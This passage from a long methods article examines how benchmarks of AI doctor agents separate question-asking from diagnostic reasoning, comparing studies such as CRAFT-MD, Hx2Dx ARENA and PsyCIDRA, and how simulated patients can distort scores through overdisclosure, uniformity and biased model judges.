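With synthetic patients, the highest overall score was 45.4%, from Grok using the outline with retrieval. With patients built from clinic records, the highest was 50.0%, from GPT-OSS-20B using the symptom tree, and the strategy with retrieval had the lowest top score of the four. Xu and colleagues suggest that the clinic patients had more typical symptoms and that the benefit of retrieval depends on the data.

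The winners are not directly comparable because Grok did not take part in the clinic-based test. Six models used all four strategies with both kinds of patient. With synthetic patients, their average overall score was 34.5% with retrieval and 31.3% in free-form interviews. With clinic-based patients, the averages were 45.4% and 46.2%. Retrieval's three-point advantage disappeared, but no other strategy clearly took the lead. A builder who picks a strategy using only synthetic patients may be fitting it to the way those patients were written.

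Formatting errors in a model's output can also affect this comparison. According to LingxiDiagBench's *About the benchmark*, the retrieval strategy works only if the model puts its reasoning between special tags. If it can't, the test silently falls back to a free-form interview, and the score listed under the retrieval strategy then comes from that interview.

### When questioning raises accuracy

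A study of hospital referrals comes closest to reversing the gap. In *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose the right hospital department for a patient, which is easier than making a diagnosis. Their fixed test has 612 finished dialogues and their live test has 860 patient records, so the cases differ.

GPT-5 averaged 79.7% on the finished dialogues. After five turns of live questioning, it scored 73.1% when choosing among one hospital's 45 departments and 81.6% when choosing among another's 25. Whether its score fell or rose in the live format therefore depended on how many departments it had to choose from.

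Longer live consultations raised some models' accuracy on the same patients and lowered others'. With 45 departments, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 65.8% before it asked anything to 73.1% after five turns of questions. HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model, gained 19 points. But DeepSeek-V2.5 fell from 62.1% to 40.6%, even though it had gained useful information. Yi-1.5 fell from 51.5% to 8.3% after a single exchange, which looks more like a breakdown in its output than the result of a bad question.

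Liu and colleagues also tested six people in both formats, with about 30 cases in each. Doctors scored 87% on finished dialogues and 82% live, nurses 85% and 69%, and laypeople 55% and 37%. The samples are small and the cases differ, but the pattern suggests live tests can be harder for people too, so a drop in a model's score does not by itself show a weakness specific to language models.

### Ruling out other causes

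Before blaming a gap on poor questioning, a tester should check for these other causes:

| Other cause of a gap | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach all the evidence | ROUNDS-Bench allows one test per turn and ten turns | Raise the limit, or see what a script can collect within it |
| The live prompt discourages requests | ROUNDS-Bench asks for tests only when necessary | Remove the request for efficiency and run the test again |
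| The scoring rule differs | LingxiDiagBench counts the whole list of codes in one table and the first code in another | Regrade all the saved answers under one rule |
| Only one format has answer choices | JAMA cases with choices against live cases without them | Keep or remove the choices in both formats |
| The program can't read some answers | GPT-OSS-20B on the clinic transcripts | Count unreadable answers separately |
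| The cases differ | Liu and colleagues' dialogues and patient records | Compare only cases that appear in both formats |
| The transcript contains hints | A psychiatrist's questions reveal a suspicion | Test the model on the doctor's turns alone |

The drop in accuracy on ROUNDS-Bench is well supported, since all 15 models did worse on the same cases with the same grader. The size of the drop, 12.75 points, is not well supported because the turn limit and the prompt could account for an unknown part of it. The JAMA comparison with answer choices uses the same cases and answer format in both conditions, but it also needs evidence that a good interviewer could have found what the models missed.

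In a smaller study, *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, ten neurosurgery residents and GPT-4o questioned the same kind of simulated patient on eight board-examination cases. Without answer choices, the residents got 70.0% right and GPT-4o 28.3%, and the residents needed at least five fewer turns on average. The simulation therefore contained enough information for a trained person to diagnose most of these cases. With answer choices, GPT-4o did about as well as the residents.

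The checks don't support either Grok's loss on the twelve-way task or its gain on the two-way task in LingxiDiagBench. The four-way loss with clinic-based patients is more credible because it appears in all five models whose output was plausible. Rerunning the comparison on matching cases, with the psychiatrists' hints removed from the transcripts, would show how much of that loss remains.

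## Separating question-asking from diagnostic reasoning

A live test's grade doesn't separate poor questions from poor reasoning, and both can add to the gathering loss. To help separate them, a tester can reuse the transcript of each interview as a fixed-transcript test. Suppose a doctor agent interviews the invented teacher and answers "depression", and a stronger model then reads the transcript. If the stronger model also answers "depression", the evidence was probably missing. If it answers "bipolar disorder", the agent probably had the evidence and misjudged it. Over many cases, this comparison gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy a model loses through its questions and how much through its reasoning.

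Question-asking and diagnostic reasoning can only be roughly separated because each limits the other. Liu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Inquiry-Diagnosis Relationship with Advanced Patient Simulators*, found that weakness in either one held back diagnosis, however strong the other was. They compare this to Liebig's law, the agricultural rule that the scarcest nutrient limits a plant's growth. The benefit of better questions therefore depends on which model interprets the answers.

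### Rereading a model's own interviews

The simplest swap changes only the form of the evidence. Johri, Jeong and colleagues did this with CRAFT-MD, which they presented in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 under the title *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models in patient interaction tasks*. They used models that are now several generations old and ran five interviews for each of 2,000 short case descriptions, most of them from medical examination questions. The doctor agent asked one short question at a time until it was confident of a diagnosis.

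The researchers then removed that diagnosis and asked the model for a new one, either with four answer choices or in its own words. The model saw the choices only after the interview, so they couldn't influence its questions. For comparison, the model also made diagnoses from the full case, from the patient's opening statement alone, and from GPT-3.5's one-paragraph summary of the interview.

| What GPT-4 read | Four answer choices | Free answer |
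|---|---|---|
| Full case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| Summary of its own interview | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| Its own interview | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| The patient's opening statement only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

The summary looks like a full case but contains only what the patient told GPT-4. It therefore divides the drop with answer choices into two parts:

$$\underbrace{82.0 - 62.7}_{19.3} = \underbrace{(82.0 - 66.9)}_{15.1} + \underbrace{(66.9 - 62.7)}_{4.2}.$$

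About 15.1 points of the drop are associated with information that never came out in the interview, and the other 4.2 with the dialogue format, which scatters the evidence across many short replies. With free answers, the drop is 22.2 points, of which 21.4 are associated with missing information and 0.8, which isn't statistically significant, with the format.

GPT-4's follow-up questions raised its multiple-choice accuracy by 10.7 points over the opening statement alone, only about a third of the 30-point gap between the opening statement and the full case. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, did slightly worse after a whole interview (42.6%) than from the opening statement (44.8%). Summarising its interviews raised its score to 51.3%, so scattered evidence seems to have been a bigger problem for Mistral than for GPT-4.

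Three details of the method make the split less exact than it appears. GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries from the patient's lines alone. If GPT-4 asked "Any fever?" and the patient replied "No", the summary could lose that finding, and the subtraction would then count it as information the interview never obtained. Some full cases also include examination findings and laboratory results, but the agent was instructed to ask about symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history, so part of the 15.1 points may reflect those instructions. Models also sometimes refused to pick an answer when an interview contained too little information, and Johri and colleagues counted each refusal as wrong. If a model refused less often after reading a summary, some of the 4.2 points reflect additional guesses.

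As a separate check, dermatologists read a sample of the interviews about skin disease and judged that GPT-4 had collected the complete relevant history in 71% of its interviews and GPT-3.5 in 31%. Missing information was therefore a problem, though its exact share of the loss is uncertain.

### Full-case and live results for seven current models

Rereading a model's own interviews shows that evidence is missing, but not what the model would do with a better interview. Hx2Dx ARENA tests this with newer models and 1,000 published cases. Ravenda and colleagues first ran every case in both formats and counted partially correct answers as successes.

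| Model | Full case | Live | Gathering loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 |

All seven losses are statistically significant and large enough to change the ranking. Luna has the best full-case score but comes third in the live test, 7 points behind GLM, so the full-case score would have been the wrong basis for choosing a model to interview patients.

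Stopping too early doesn't explain the losses. For most models, interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than those that ended in a correct one, and included about one more test. Luna and Gemma both used almost all of their 50 turns, yet their live scores differ by more than 20 points. GLM ordered many more tests than any other model, so its advantage as an interviewer may come from those tests as well as from the questions it asked the patient.

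Ravenda and colleagues also compare medical specialties. Average live accuracy was lowest in lung disease, at 26.9%, and among the highest in psychiatry, at 51.3%, although psychiatry had only 18 cases. They suggest that a case is harder when the decisive evidence lies further from the patient's first complaint. This is plausible, since a lung diagnosis may depend on a scan or a workplace exposure that the agent has to think of. But they report results by specialty only for the live test, so we can't tell whether lung cases are harder to investigate or harder to diagnose even when the model is given the full case.

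### Giving every model GLM's interviews

In a *transcript transfer*, one model conducts the interview and another gives the diagnosis. Ravenda and colleagues took the interviews by GLM, the best performer in live consultations, and removed its final diagnoses. They gave each of the other models the opening referral, GLM's questions and test requests, and all the replies. They presented GLM's messages as the receiving model's own earlier messages, and that model then had to give a diagnosis without asking anything more.

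All six models did better with GLM's interviews than with their own. Let $F$ be a model's full-case accuracy, $L$ its live accuracy and $T$ its accuracy from the transferred interviews. The gathering loss then divides into two parts:

$$F - L = \underbrace{(T - L)}_{\text{recovered with GLM's interviews}} + \underbrace{(F - T)}_{\text{remaining}}.$$

| Model | Accuracy from GLM's interviews | Recovered, in points | Remaining, in points |
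|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 56.3% | 8.9 | 27.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.1% | 3.8 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 52.2% | 13.7 | 22.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 48.0% | 24.4 | 9.9 |
| Ministral 8B | 45.9% | 24.0 | 10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.9% | 19.2 | 10.2 |

Luna and Llama have similar gathering losses, but the losses divide very differently. When Llama diagnoses from GLM's interviews instead of its own, it recovers 24.4 of its 34.3 lost points, or 71%, and diagnoses about twice as many cases. Its own interviews were therefore the main problem.

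GLM's interviews recover only 8.9 of the 36.5 points Luna lost, or 24%. Luna diagnosed 83.9% of the same cases from the full evidence, so the remaining 27.6 points don't show that it reasons badly. Most likely, GLM's interviews also lacked much of the information Luna needed, since GLM itself scored 25.3 points lower live than on the full cases.

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that the models fail mainly at gathering evidence. The transfer directly supports this for the three weakest models. For the stronger models, the conclusion depends more on the full-case scores, because even the best available interviewer recovered less than half of the loss.

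When every model read GLM's interviews, the gap between the best and worst models narrowed from 32.5 points to 11.4. The ranking also returned to the full-case order, with Luna first and Gemma last, as we would expect if Luna's third place in the live test came from its interviewing. However, Luna's lead over GLM (56.3% against 54.4%) isn't statistically significant.

Luna leads Llama by 23.8 points when each conducts its own interviews, by 8.3 when both read GLM's interviews, and by 26.0 when both read the full cases. The narrower gap on GLM's interviews suggests that most of the difference between the models comes from interviewing, but it doesn't mean that they reason almost equally well. GLM's interviews may leave out findings that Luna can interpret and Llama can't, which would make the two models' reasoning look more alike than it is.

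### What else the transfer changed

The split is only as good as the assumption that the transfer changes nothing except the evidence.

When GLM requested a scan or another image, it also wrote a description of it, and the receiving models got both. A model that reads X-rays poorly could rely on GLM's description. Part of Llama's 24.4-point gain may therefore come from GLM's skill at reading images, which is diagnostic reasoning rather than question-asking. Repeating the transfer without the descriptions would show how much of the gain depends on them.

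GLM's requests can also reveal which diagnosis it suspected. If it asks about a trip to the tropics and then orders a malaria test, the next model has a strong hint before it sees the result. The animated interviewer's questions in the DAIC-WOZ depression interviews gave classifiers a similar shortcut. The hint may be even stronger here because the requests appear to the receiving model as its own. A tester could count how often the other models repeat GLM's wrong diagnoses. If they make the same mistakes far more often from GLM's interviews than from their own, GLM's requests are probably influencing their diagnoses.

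Both problems would make the recovered part too large. The remaining part has a different problem, because the full case includes tests that may establish the diagnosis by themselves, such as a late biopsy. A model given the full case gets the biopsy result immediately, while a doctor agent must first suspect a disease that would justify a biopsy. This is still a problem of gathering information, but it can depend more on medical reasoning than on asking the patient better questions. To separate the two, a tester could score the full cases once with all the tests and once without the definitive ones.

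A full case may also reflect hindsight, since its writer knew the diagnosis when choosing what to include. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured how much this could matter, using records of 1,053 emergency patients. Four models chose among 50 groups of diagnoses. They were right 25.4% of the time when given the patient's details at arrival and past medical history, and 39.7% of the time when given summaries that a language model had written from the discharge notes, a method some benchmarks use. They were right 45.3% of the time when given the histories in the discharge notes themselves.

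Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the texts left these gaps unchanged. Zhu and colleagues think that words such as "melena" (black stools from bleeding in the gut) point to the diagnosis without naming it. They call the gaps an upper bound on the effect of hindsight, because the arrival records lack the history a doctor would have taken at the bedside. A good interviewer could have obtained some of the extra information without hindsight.

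The case reports in Hx2Dx ARENA were also written after the diagnosis. The live test uses the same material, but a doctor agent gets it only in pieces, so the agent probably benefits less from the report author's choice of what to include. Some of the gathering loss could therefore come from losing the benefit of hindsight, which no interviewer can recover. Rankings may be less affected. When Zhu and colleagues let six agents order examinations as well, the agents scored 7.2 points higher on average if they started from the summaries instead of the arrival records, but their ranking barely changed.

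Partial credit matters most for the weakest models. In the live test, 67–76% of their successes were only partially correct, and Llama gave the exact diagnosis in 7.7% of cases. If GLM has ordered a lymph node biopsy, a model that answers "lymphoma" may earn partial credit without interpreting much. Ravenda and colleagues tabulate exact diagnoses only for the live test, so readers can't use the tables to recalculate the split with only exact diagnoses counted as correct. Publishing the same figures for the full cases and the transfer would make that possible.

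Gemini both grades answers and is one of the models tested, but this matters less here because any bias towards its own answers cancels out in the subtraction if it is equal in every format. Gemini also has the second-largest gathering loss, so interviewing a copy of itself doesn't seem to have helped it much.

The evidence also differs in format, since a model reads the transfer as a long dialogue and the full case as a single prompt. In Hx2Dx ARENA, the effect of this difference is part of the remaining loss. CRAFT-MD's summaries offer a way to separate it. A program could list every reply and result from GLM's interview in the layout of a full case, without GLM's own words. This would also remove the image readings and many of the hints in GLM's requests.

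These problems make the exact shares uncertain, so Llama's 71% is only a rough estimate of how much of its loss comes from questioning. They are less likely to overturn the finding that weak models interview badly, since Llama, Ministral and Gemma all gained at least 19 points.

### Counting the facts an interview collects

A tester can also measure the evidence directly. Long, Bao and Wei (2026), in *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, divided 1,000 cases into small separate facts and recorded which ones each doctor agent uncovered. Their *information coverage rate* is

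$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of facts the agent collected}}{\text{number of facts in the case}}.$$

Collecting facts and diagnosing from them turned out to be quite different abilities. The averages below are over five sets of 200 cases each.

| Model | Coverage in the live test | Live accuracy | Full-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 39.8% | 40.7% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.1% | 22.3% | 36.5% |

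Qwen2.5-7B, a small and older model, uncovered more of the facts but diagnosed about half as many patients correctly. Larger versions of Qwen2.5 diagnosed better but collected hardly any more facts. *The Dialogue That Heals* (2025) reports a similar result from a different method, which scores models' questions separately and has every model diagnose from the same interviews, conducted by one model. Models with similar diagnostic scores differed widely in how well they asked questions, and some specialised medical models diagnosed well but interviewed poorly.

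One weakness of coverage is that it counts every fact equally. Suppose the teacher's case contains 20 facts and an agent collects every fact except the ten elated days. It scores 95% but misses the one fact that would change the diagnosis. Another agent might ask about her mood, her sleep and any elated periods, and correctly diagnose bipolar disorder with 25% coverage. Long and colleagues acknowledge that higher coverage doesn't always mean better information gathering, and that several sets of facts can justify the same diagnosis.

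High coverage alone doesn't show that an agent asks good questions. It would be more useful to have clinicians mark the facts that separate the correct diagnosis from its closest alternatives, then count how often the agent finds them. If an agent finds them all and still gives the wrong diagnosis, the mistake is much more likely to be in its reasoning.

### Crossing every interviewer with every diagnostician

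In a *crossed design*, every diagnostician reads every interviewer's transcripts. With seven models in both roles, that makes 49 combinations. The Hx2Dx results cover 13 of them, seven in which a model reads its own interviews and six in which another model reads GLM's.

One missing combination is the reverse transfer, in which GLM diagnoses from Llama's interviews. If GLM also scored about 24%, Llama's interviews probably lacked the evidence. If it scored 45%, Llama had often collected enough evidence and failed to use it. The existing transfer can't distinguish these possibilities because it replaces Llama's interviews with better ones. Completing the design would require only 36 more rounds of diagnosis from the saved transcripts.

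*From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses* (Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi et al., 2026) reports a small crossed experiment in psychiatry. Its system, PsyCIDRA, uses one agent to interview the patient and another to diagnose from the transcript. The interviewer can keep private notes, look up the official diagnostic criteria and consult 60 pieces of expert advice, such as how to question a guarded patient. The diagnostician can also look up the criteria, and must set out the supporting, conflicting and missing evidence before it answers.

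The researchers compared both agents with plain versions that had simpler instructions and none of these tools. Each interviewer questioned the same 53 simulated patients for up to 16 exchanges, and both diagnosticians then read each transcript. They repeated this with four language models. The figures show how often the system listed the correct diagnosis first.

| Language model | Both plain | Only the diagnostician has tools | Only the interviewer has tools | Both have tools |
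|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.6% | 75.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3% | 71.7% | 64.2% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.2% | 67.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.2% | 64.2% | 75.5% | 75.5% |

With Terra, the better-equipped interviewer added five correct diagnoses when the plain diagnostician read its transcripts. The better-equipped diagnostician added only one when it read the plain interviewer's transcripts. Both DeepSeek models also gained more from the better-equipped interviewer than from the better-equipped diagnostician.

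GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran with reasoning switched off, showed the opposite pattern. It started with 33 correct diagnoses. Improving only the interviewer added one, improving only the diagnostician added five, and improving both added eight. The better interviewer therefore added one correct diagnosis with the plain diagnostician and three with the better one. Neither number is the interviewer's true contribution, because better evidence helps more when the diagnostician can use it. A single transcript transfer would have given only one of the two numbers.

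These differences are small, most of them only a few patients. The researchers had also used the 53 cases while developing the system, so its instructions may fit them unusually well. Two psychologists who read a sample of Terra's interviews rated the better-equipped interviewer higher on rapport and flow but about the same on diagnostic questioning, so their ratings don't clearly explain the five extra diagnoses.

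On 81 new cases, the complete system put the correct diagnosis first 60.5% of the time, compared with 51.9% for the plain version. This is better evidence that the system works on unfamiliar simulated patients. But Mohammadi and colleagues changed both agents at once in that test, so the result can't show which agent produced the improvement.

The answer also depends on how different the competing models are. Long and colleagues swapped GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-7B between the two roles:

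| Interviewer | Qwen2.5-7B diagnoses | GPT-5-mini diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.6% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 27.1% | 51.5% |

Changing the diagnostician altered accuracy by 24 to 32 points, while changing the interviewer altered it by less than 7. Diagnostic reasoning seems to matter far more than question-asking in this comparison, which is unsurprising because one model is much weaker at diagnosis.

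But the roles in this experiment weren't fully separate. After the diagnostician proposed an answer, the same model checked whether the evidence supported it and identified missing evidence for the interviewer, which then asked more questions. When GPT-5-mini took over the diagnosis and the checking, Qwen's coverage as an interviewer rose from 46.0% to 63.9%. Some of the apparent improvement from better diagnosis therefore came from better questions.

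This kind of feedback may be a good way to build a diagnostic system, but it makes question-asking and diagnostic reasoning harder to measure separately. For a clean comparison, every interview has to be complete before any diagnostician reads it.

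## Checking whether the simulated patient distorts scores

Pairing each interviewer with each diagnostician can't expose a faulty simulated patient, because every interviewer questions the same one. If that patient reveals too much, all the interviews improve and the doctor agents score higher than they should. A test builder therefore has to check the patient separately.

In the earlier notation, the distortion for one doctor agent is

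$$\Delta = V(\pi_\alpha, f, \hat{P}) - V(\pi_\alpha, f, P),$$

its accuracy with simulated patients minus its accuracy with real ones. If $\Delta$ is the same for every agent, the scores are wrong but the ranking is right. The ranking can change when a fault helps some agents more than others, and most known faults probably do. A talkative patient, for example, rescues an agent that asks poor questions but adds little for one that would have found out anyway.

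### Known faults and their direction

| Fault | How it might look in the invented teacher | Likely effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Telling too much | She mentions the ten elated days when asked how she is | Raises it, most for poor interviewers |
| Polished or clinical language | She reports "a distinct period of elevated mood" | Raises it, most for models that depend on textbook wording |
| Invented facts | She denies the elated days, or adds a bipolar brother | Lowers or raises it, depending on the fact |
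| Hints from knowing the diagnosis | She keeps returning to her changes of mood | Raises it |
| Too little variety | Every bipolar patient in the test has much the same history | Usually raises it, because unusual cases are missing |

Language models playing patients tend to disclose too much and sound too articulate. Xu and colleagues compared simulated replies with those of real outpatients and found that the simulated replies were longer and more polished, and often revealed symptoms all at once. In *Patient-Ψ*, Wang, Milani and colleagues (2024) had 20 mental health experts talk to GPT-4 as it played a patient from a general description of depression or anxiety. The experts found it too forthcoming, and one said the sessions felt "almost like doing therapy with a therapist".

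A simulated patient may reveal more facts because the doctor asks for more. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026) compares 240 recorded practice consultations, in which medical students played both doctor and patient, with consultations in which language models played both roles. The simulated patients mentioned 47–52% of the facts on their information sheets, compared with 44% for the students. But the simulated doctors also covered more of the examiners' checklist, 75–87% compared with 69%. The share of facts revealed divided by the share of the checklist covered was 0.64 for the students and 0.55–0.64 for the models, so the extra facts probably came out because the doctors asked for more. An audit should therefore count the facts that the patient reveals without being asked a suitable question.

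### The average patient

Too little variety is the hardest of these faults to notice, because each interview can look plausible on its own. *The Average Patient* (2026) measured it with questionnaires. One was the PHQ-9, in which people rate nine symptoms of depression from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), for a total of 0 to 27. Seventeen models played patients and completed the questionnaires, usually from a one-line description that gave only the severity. The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of real respondents who had the same totals.

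Two people with the same total can have quite different illnesses. One person with 18 points might have all nine symptoms at level 2, while another has six at level 3 and none of the other three. Their answers differ by one point on six symptoms and by two points on three, which makes 12 points. The study's measure of variety is the average of this difference,

$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k |X_k - X'_k|\right],$$

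where $X_k$ and $X'_k$ are the answers of two randomly chosen people to question $k$, and both have the total $t$.

By this measure, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents, depending on the model and the questionnaire. At PHQ-9 totals of 15–24, at most 4.5% of the simulated patients' answers were "not at all", compared with 10–15% of real respondents' answers. The proposed explanation is that a model gives each symptom the level typical of the named illness and severity, which produces an average patient with every symptom to a middling degree. Symptoms that seem untypical can disappear altogether. On a questionnaire about physical complaints, 21% of simulated patients reported fainting spells, compared with 76% of real respondents with the same totals.

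People are better than models at pretending to be ill. In one dataset, 39 uninjured students were told to fake an injury for money. They answered "not at all" 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while no model playing an injured student did so more than 37% as often. The groups are small, but the results suggest that acting ill doesn't necessarily cause this fault.

The researchers then had an assessment agent interview simulated patients and rate their symptoms. The agent placed 20–26% of patients in the correct severity band when they knew only their severity, and 42–61% when they had a real person's symptom profile. Most of the difference came from how the severity-only patients described their symptoms. When assigned mild to moderately severe depression, they described something worse, and the agent rated 99–100% of them above their band. Five graduate students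 without clinical training read 64 of the transcripts and were also less accurate with the severity-only patients, placing 35% of them correctly compared with 56% of those with symptom profiles.

The same fault inflated another score. Patients with real profiles lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms. The agent correctly identified 96–98% of their symptoms as present or absent, whereas marking every symptom as present would have scored 81%. Patients given only a severity level lacked almost no symptoms, so marking everything as present would have scored just as well as the agent did. This matters for diagnosis because clinicians rule out illnesses partly by the symptoms a patient lacks.

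A simulated patient should distort scores less when it follows a detailed script. With twelve published personas that give the severity of each key symptom, the agent reached the labelled band in 22–62% of interviews, about as often as with real profiles. But interviews with different personas still varied 1.6 to 2.2 times less than interviews based on real profiles.

Adding a life story doesn't solve the problem. A description that names one of four severities carries at most $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, so it can't make patients differ much. A set of 400 client histories carries up to $\log_2 400 \approx 8.6$ bits, enough for every client to answer differently. Yet only 43–68% of the models' answer patterns for these clients were distinct, compared with 97–98% for real respondents with the same totals. The models apparently didn't infer from a person's history which symptoms that person would lack.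 Giving the model a real symptom profile to put into words worked better, restoring half to two thirds of the variation. Someone building a simulated patient can therefore list absent symptoms in the script as well as present ones.

### An audit in five checks

1. Compare a sample of replies with the script, turn by turn.
2. Have clinicians interview the patients without knowing the diagnosis or which version of the patient they are talking to.
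3. Run the same doctor agents with a different model playing the patient.
4. Run them again with a stricter and a looser disclosure rule.
5. Compare the doctor agents' rankings across all these runs.

The first two checks show whether the patient has a fault, and the other three show whether the fault changes the test's conclusions. It makes sense to run the checks on real or invented cases that won't appear in the final test, so that the builder doesn't adjust the patient to fit the test cases.

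### Checking replies against the script

The auditor marks whether the script supports each reply, whether the disclosure rule allowed it at that point, and whether a patient would put it that way. Liu and colleagues had a physician do this for their simulated outpatients. One patient, who had chest tightness when walking, reported "no obvious chest pain", which the physician thought sounded clinical. The patient also didn't mention that the episodes had become more frequent over the previous three days. The doctor agent hadn't asked about that, so whether the omission is a fault depends on the disclosure rule.

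A clean sample can give too much reassurance. If an auditor checks 100 replies from different interviews and finds no invented facts, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, and assuming the errors are independent, the chance of at least one invented fact in a 20-turn interview is

$$1 - 0.97^{20} \approx 46\%.$$

A language model can do an initial check of many more replies. In the *Patient-Ψ* study, GPT-4 identified the simulated patients' core beliefs from the conversations about as well as the experts did, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.77. In Bonzi and colleagues' system, a controller model scores each reply from 0 to 10 for consistency with the patient's sheet before the doctor receives it, and a second model rewrites any reply that scores 8 or lower.

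That controller checks for contradictions, so it could approve a reply that reveals the whole sheet. With Claude Haiku 4.5 in all the roles, adding the controller raised the share of facts the patient revealed from 52% to 54%. To prevent excessive disclosure, the controller would also need the disclosure rule and the doctor's question.

### Blind interviews with the simulated patient

Mohammadi and colleagues tested the simulated patients used in their interviewing experiments by having two psychology experts interview patients based on 30 cases, each simulated in two versions. In the baseline version, GPT-5.6 Terra played the patient directly from the clinical record. In the other, it used a structured profile from a system called PsyCPG. The profile lists each fact with its timeframe and when the patient may reveal it. Each expert interviewed only one version of a given case, without knowing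 which, and wrote down a diagnosis before seeing the record.

| Result in 30 interviews | Raw record | PsyCPG profile |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive disclosure | 11 | 3 |
| Artificial expression | 12 | 2 |
| Unsupported facts | 2 | 1 |
| At least one error of any kind | 16 | 4 |
| Expert reached the intended diagnosis | 24 | 29 |

The experts also rated the PsyCPG patients as more authentic, at 4.50 out of 5 compared with 3.47. Encouragingly, they made more correct diagnoses from patients who revealed less, which would normally make diagnosis harder. Five diagnoses improved and none got worse. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all five would have been improvements about one time in 32.

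But the improvement may have come from making the simulated patients more typical than the people in the records. The model that wrote the profiles was given the diagnosis and could add experiences and effects on daily life that fitted it. The simulated patient is no longer given the diagnosis, but Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that these additions can still hint at it. This could explain why the intended diagnosis was reached in 29 of 30 cases.

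The profiles record whether each fact came from the source case, the diagnosis or the invented life story. A builder could therefore remove the facts based on the diagnosis and repeat the interviews. If the number of correct diagnoses fell back to about 24, those facts were making the patients easier to diagnose.

The filtering of cases also needs checking. Of the researchers' 320 original cases, 212 passed their quality checks. If confusing or unusual cases failed more often, the remaining cases would be easier than the original set. Clinicians could check whether this happened by diagnosing a sample of the excluded cases.

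### Why a high realism rating isn't enough

The simulated patient in LingxiDiagBench, played by Qwen3-32B, averaged 4.67 out of 5 on six scales, while the real patients averaged 4.30. A simulated patient can't be more realistic than a real one, so the scales must also be measuring something other than realism.

Xu and colleagues used three language models as judges. For scoring natural behaviour, they told the judges that real psychiatric patients give short, plain answers, and defined extremely short replies as the most human. Chinese replies of more than about 30 characters counted as typical of AI. The simulated patient was prompted to show similar qualities, so the judges partly measured how well it followed its instructions. The tiny Qwen3-1.7B came second, with 4.65, which suggests that short replies raise the score considerably. One judge also belongs to the same Qwen3 family as the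 two top scorers.

The scales for factual consistency also have problems. For honesty, the judges check whether the patient admits not knowing things that are missing from the record. But real patients know much more about their lives than the record contains, so a true answer can look invented. This may be why real patients scored only 3.93 for honesty, while the Qwen3-32B patient scored 4.51. For accuracy, by contrast, the judges are told to excuse invented details that fit the diagnosis, although such details could make a patient too typical.

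It would be better to choose the simulated patient whose ratings are closest to those of real patients. Across the six scales, the Qwen3-32B patient's ratings differ from those of real patients by an average of 0.37 points, and the Baichuan-M2-32B patient's by 0.16. By that standard, Baichuan would have been the better choice, although its overall score was lower.

Model judges can also disagree with people about which patient is more realistic. Wang and colleagues built their *Patient-Ψ* patients from psychologists' descriptions of a person's beliefs, habits of thought and ways of coping, and gave them conversational styles such as "reserved" or "upset". Experts found these patients much more realistic than plain GPT-4 and gave them 4.10 out of 5 for realism. GPT-4 and Llama 3 judged the same conversations but tended to rate plain GPT-4 as more realistic, and they gave the *Patient-Ψ* patients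 3.53 and 3.06 respectively. GPT-4 gave its highest ratings to the plain GPT-4 patient, whose explicit, therapist-like speech the experts had found unrealistic.

Results from the French practice consultations support the same conclusion. GPT-4o mini rated the students' recorded conversations 3.21 out of 5 for naturalness, and the dialogues from three of the four models higher. It gave its highest rating, 3.60, to dialogues it had generated itself. It may have rated the recorded conversations lower because of the hesitations and repetitions of ordinary speech, and because of transcription errors.

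Model judges therefore seem more useful for checking facts than for judging realism. Even when humans rate realism, their comments can be more useful than their average score. Three clinicians gave AgentClinic's simulated patients an average of 6.7 out of 10 for realism. They also commented that the patients talked too much and unnecessarily repeated the doctor's questions, both of which a builder could fix.

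### Changing the model that plays the patient

Liu and colleagues repeated their hospital referral test with DeepSeek-Chat instead of GPT-4o as the patient, and concluded that the ranking of the doctor agents stayed broadly the same.

Their results for the two hospitals seem to be swapped in one of the two experiments. With GPT-4o as the patient, all eight models below do better when choosing among 25 departments than among 45, as expected. With DeepSeek as the patient, the published figures show the reverse for seven of them. The table gives accuracy after five turns, with the DeepSeek columns switched back on the assumption that they were published in the wrong order.

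| Doctor agent | 45 departments, GPT-4o patient | 45 departments, DeepSeek patient | 25 departments, GPT-4o patient | 25 departments, DeepSeek patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 69.5% | 77.0% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.1% | 63.9% | 68.4% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 56.1% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 47.6% | 45.6% | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8% | 53.5% | 48.8% | 50.8% |
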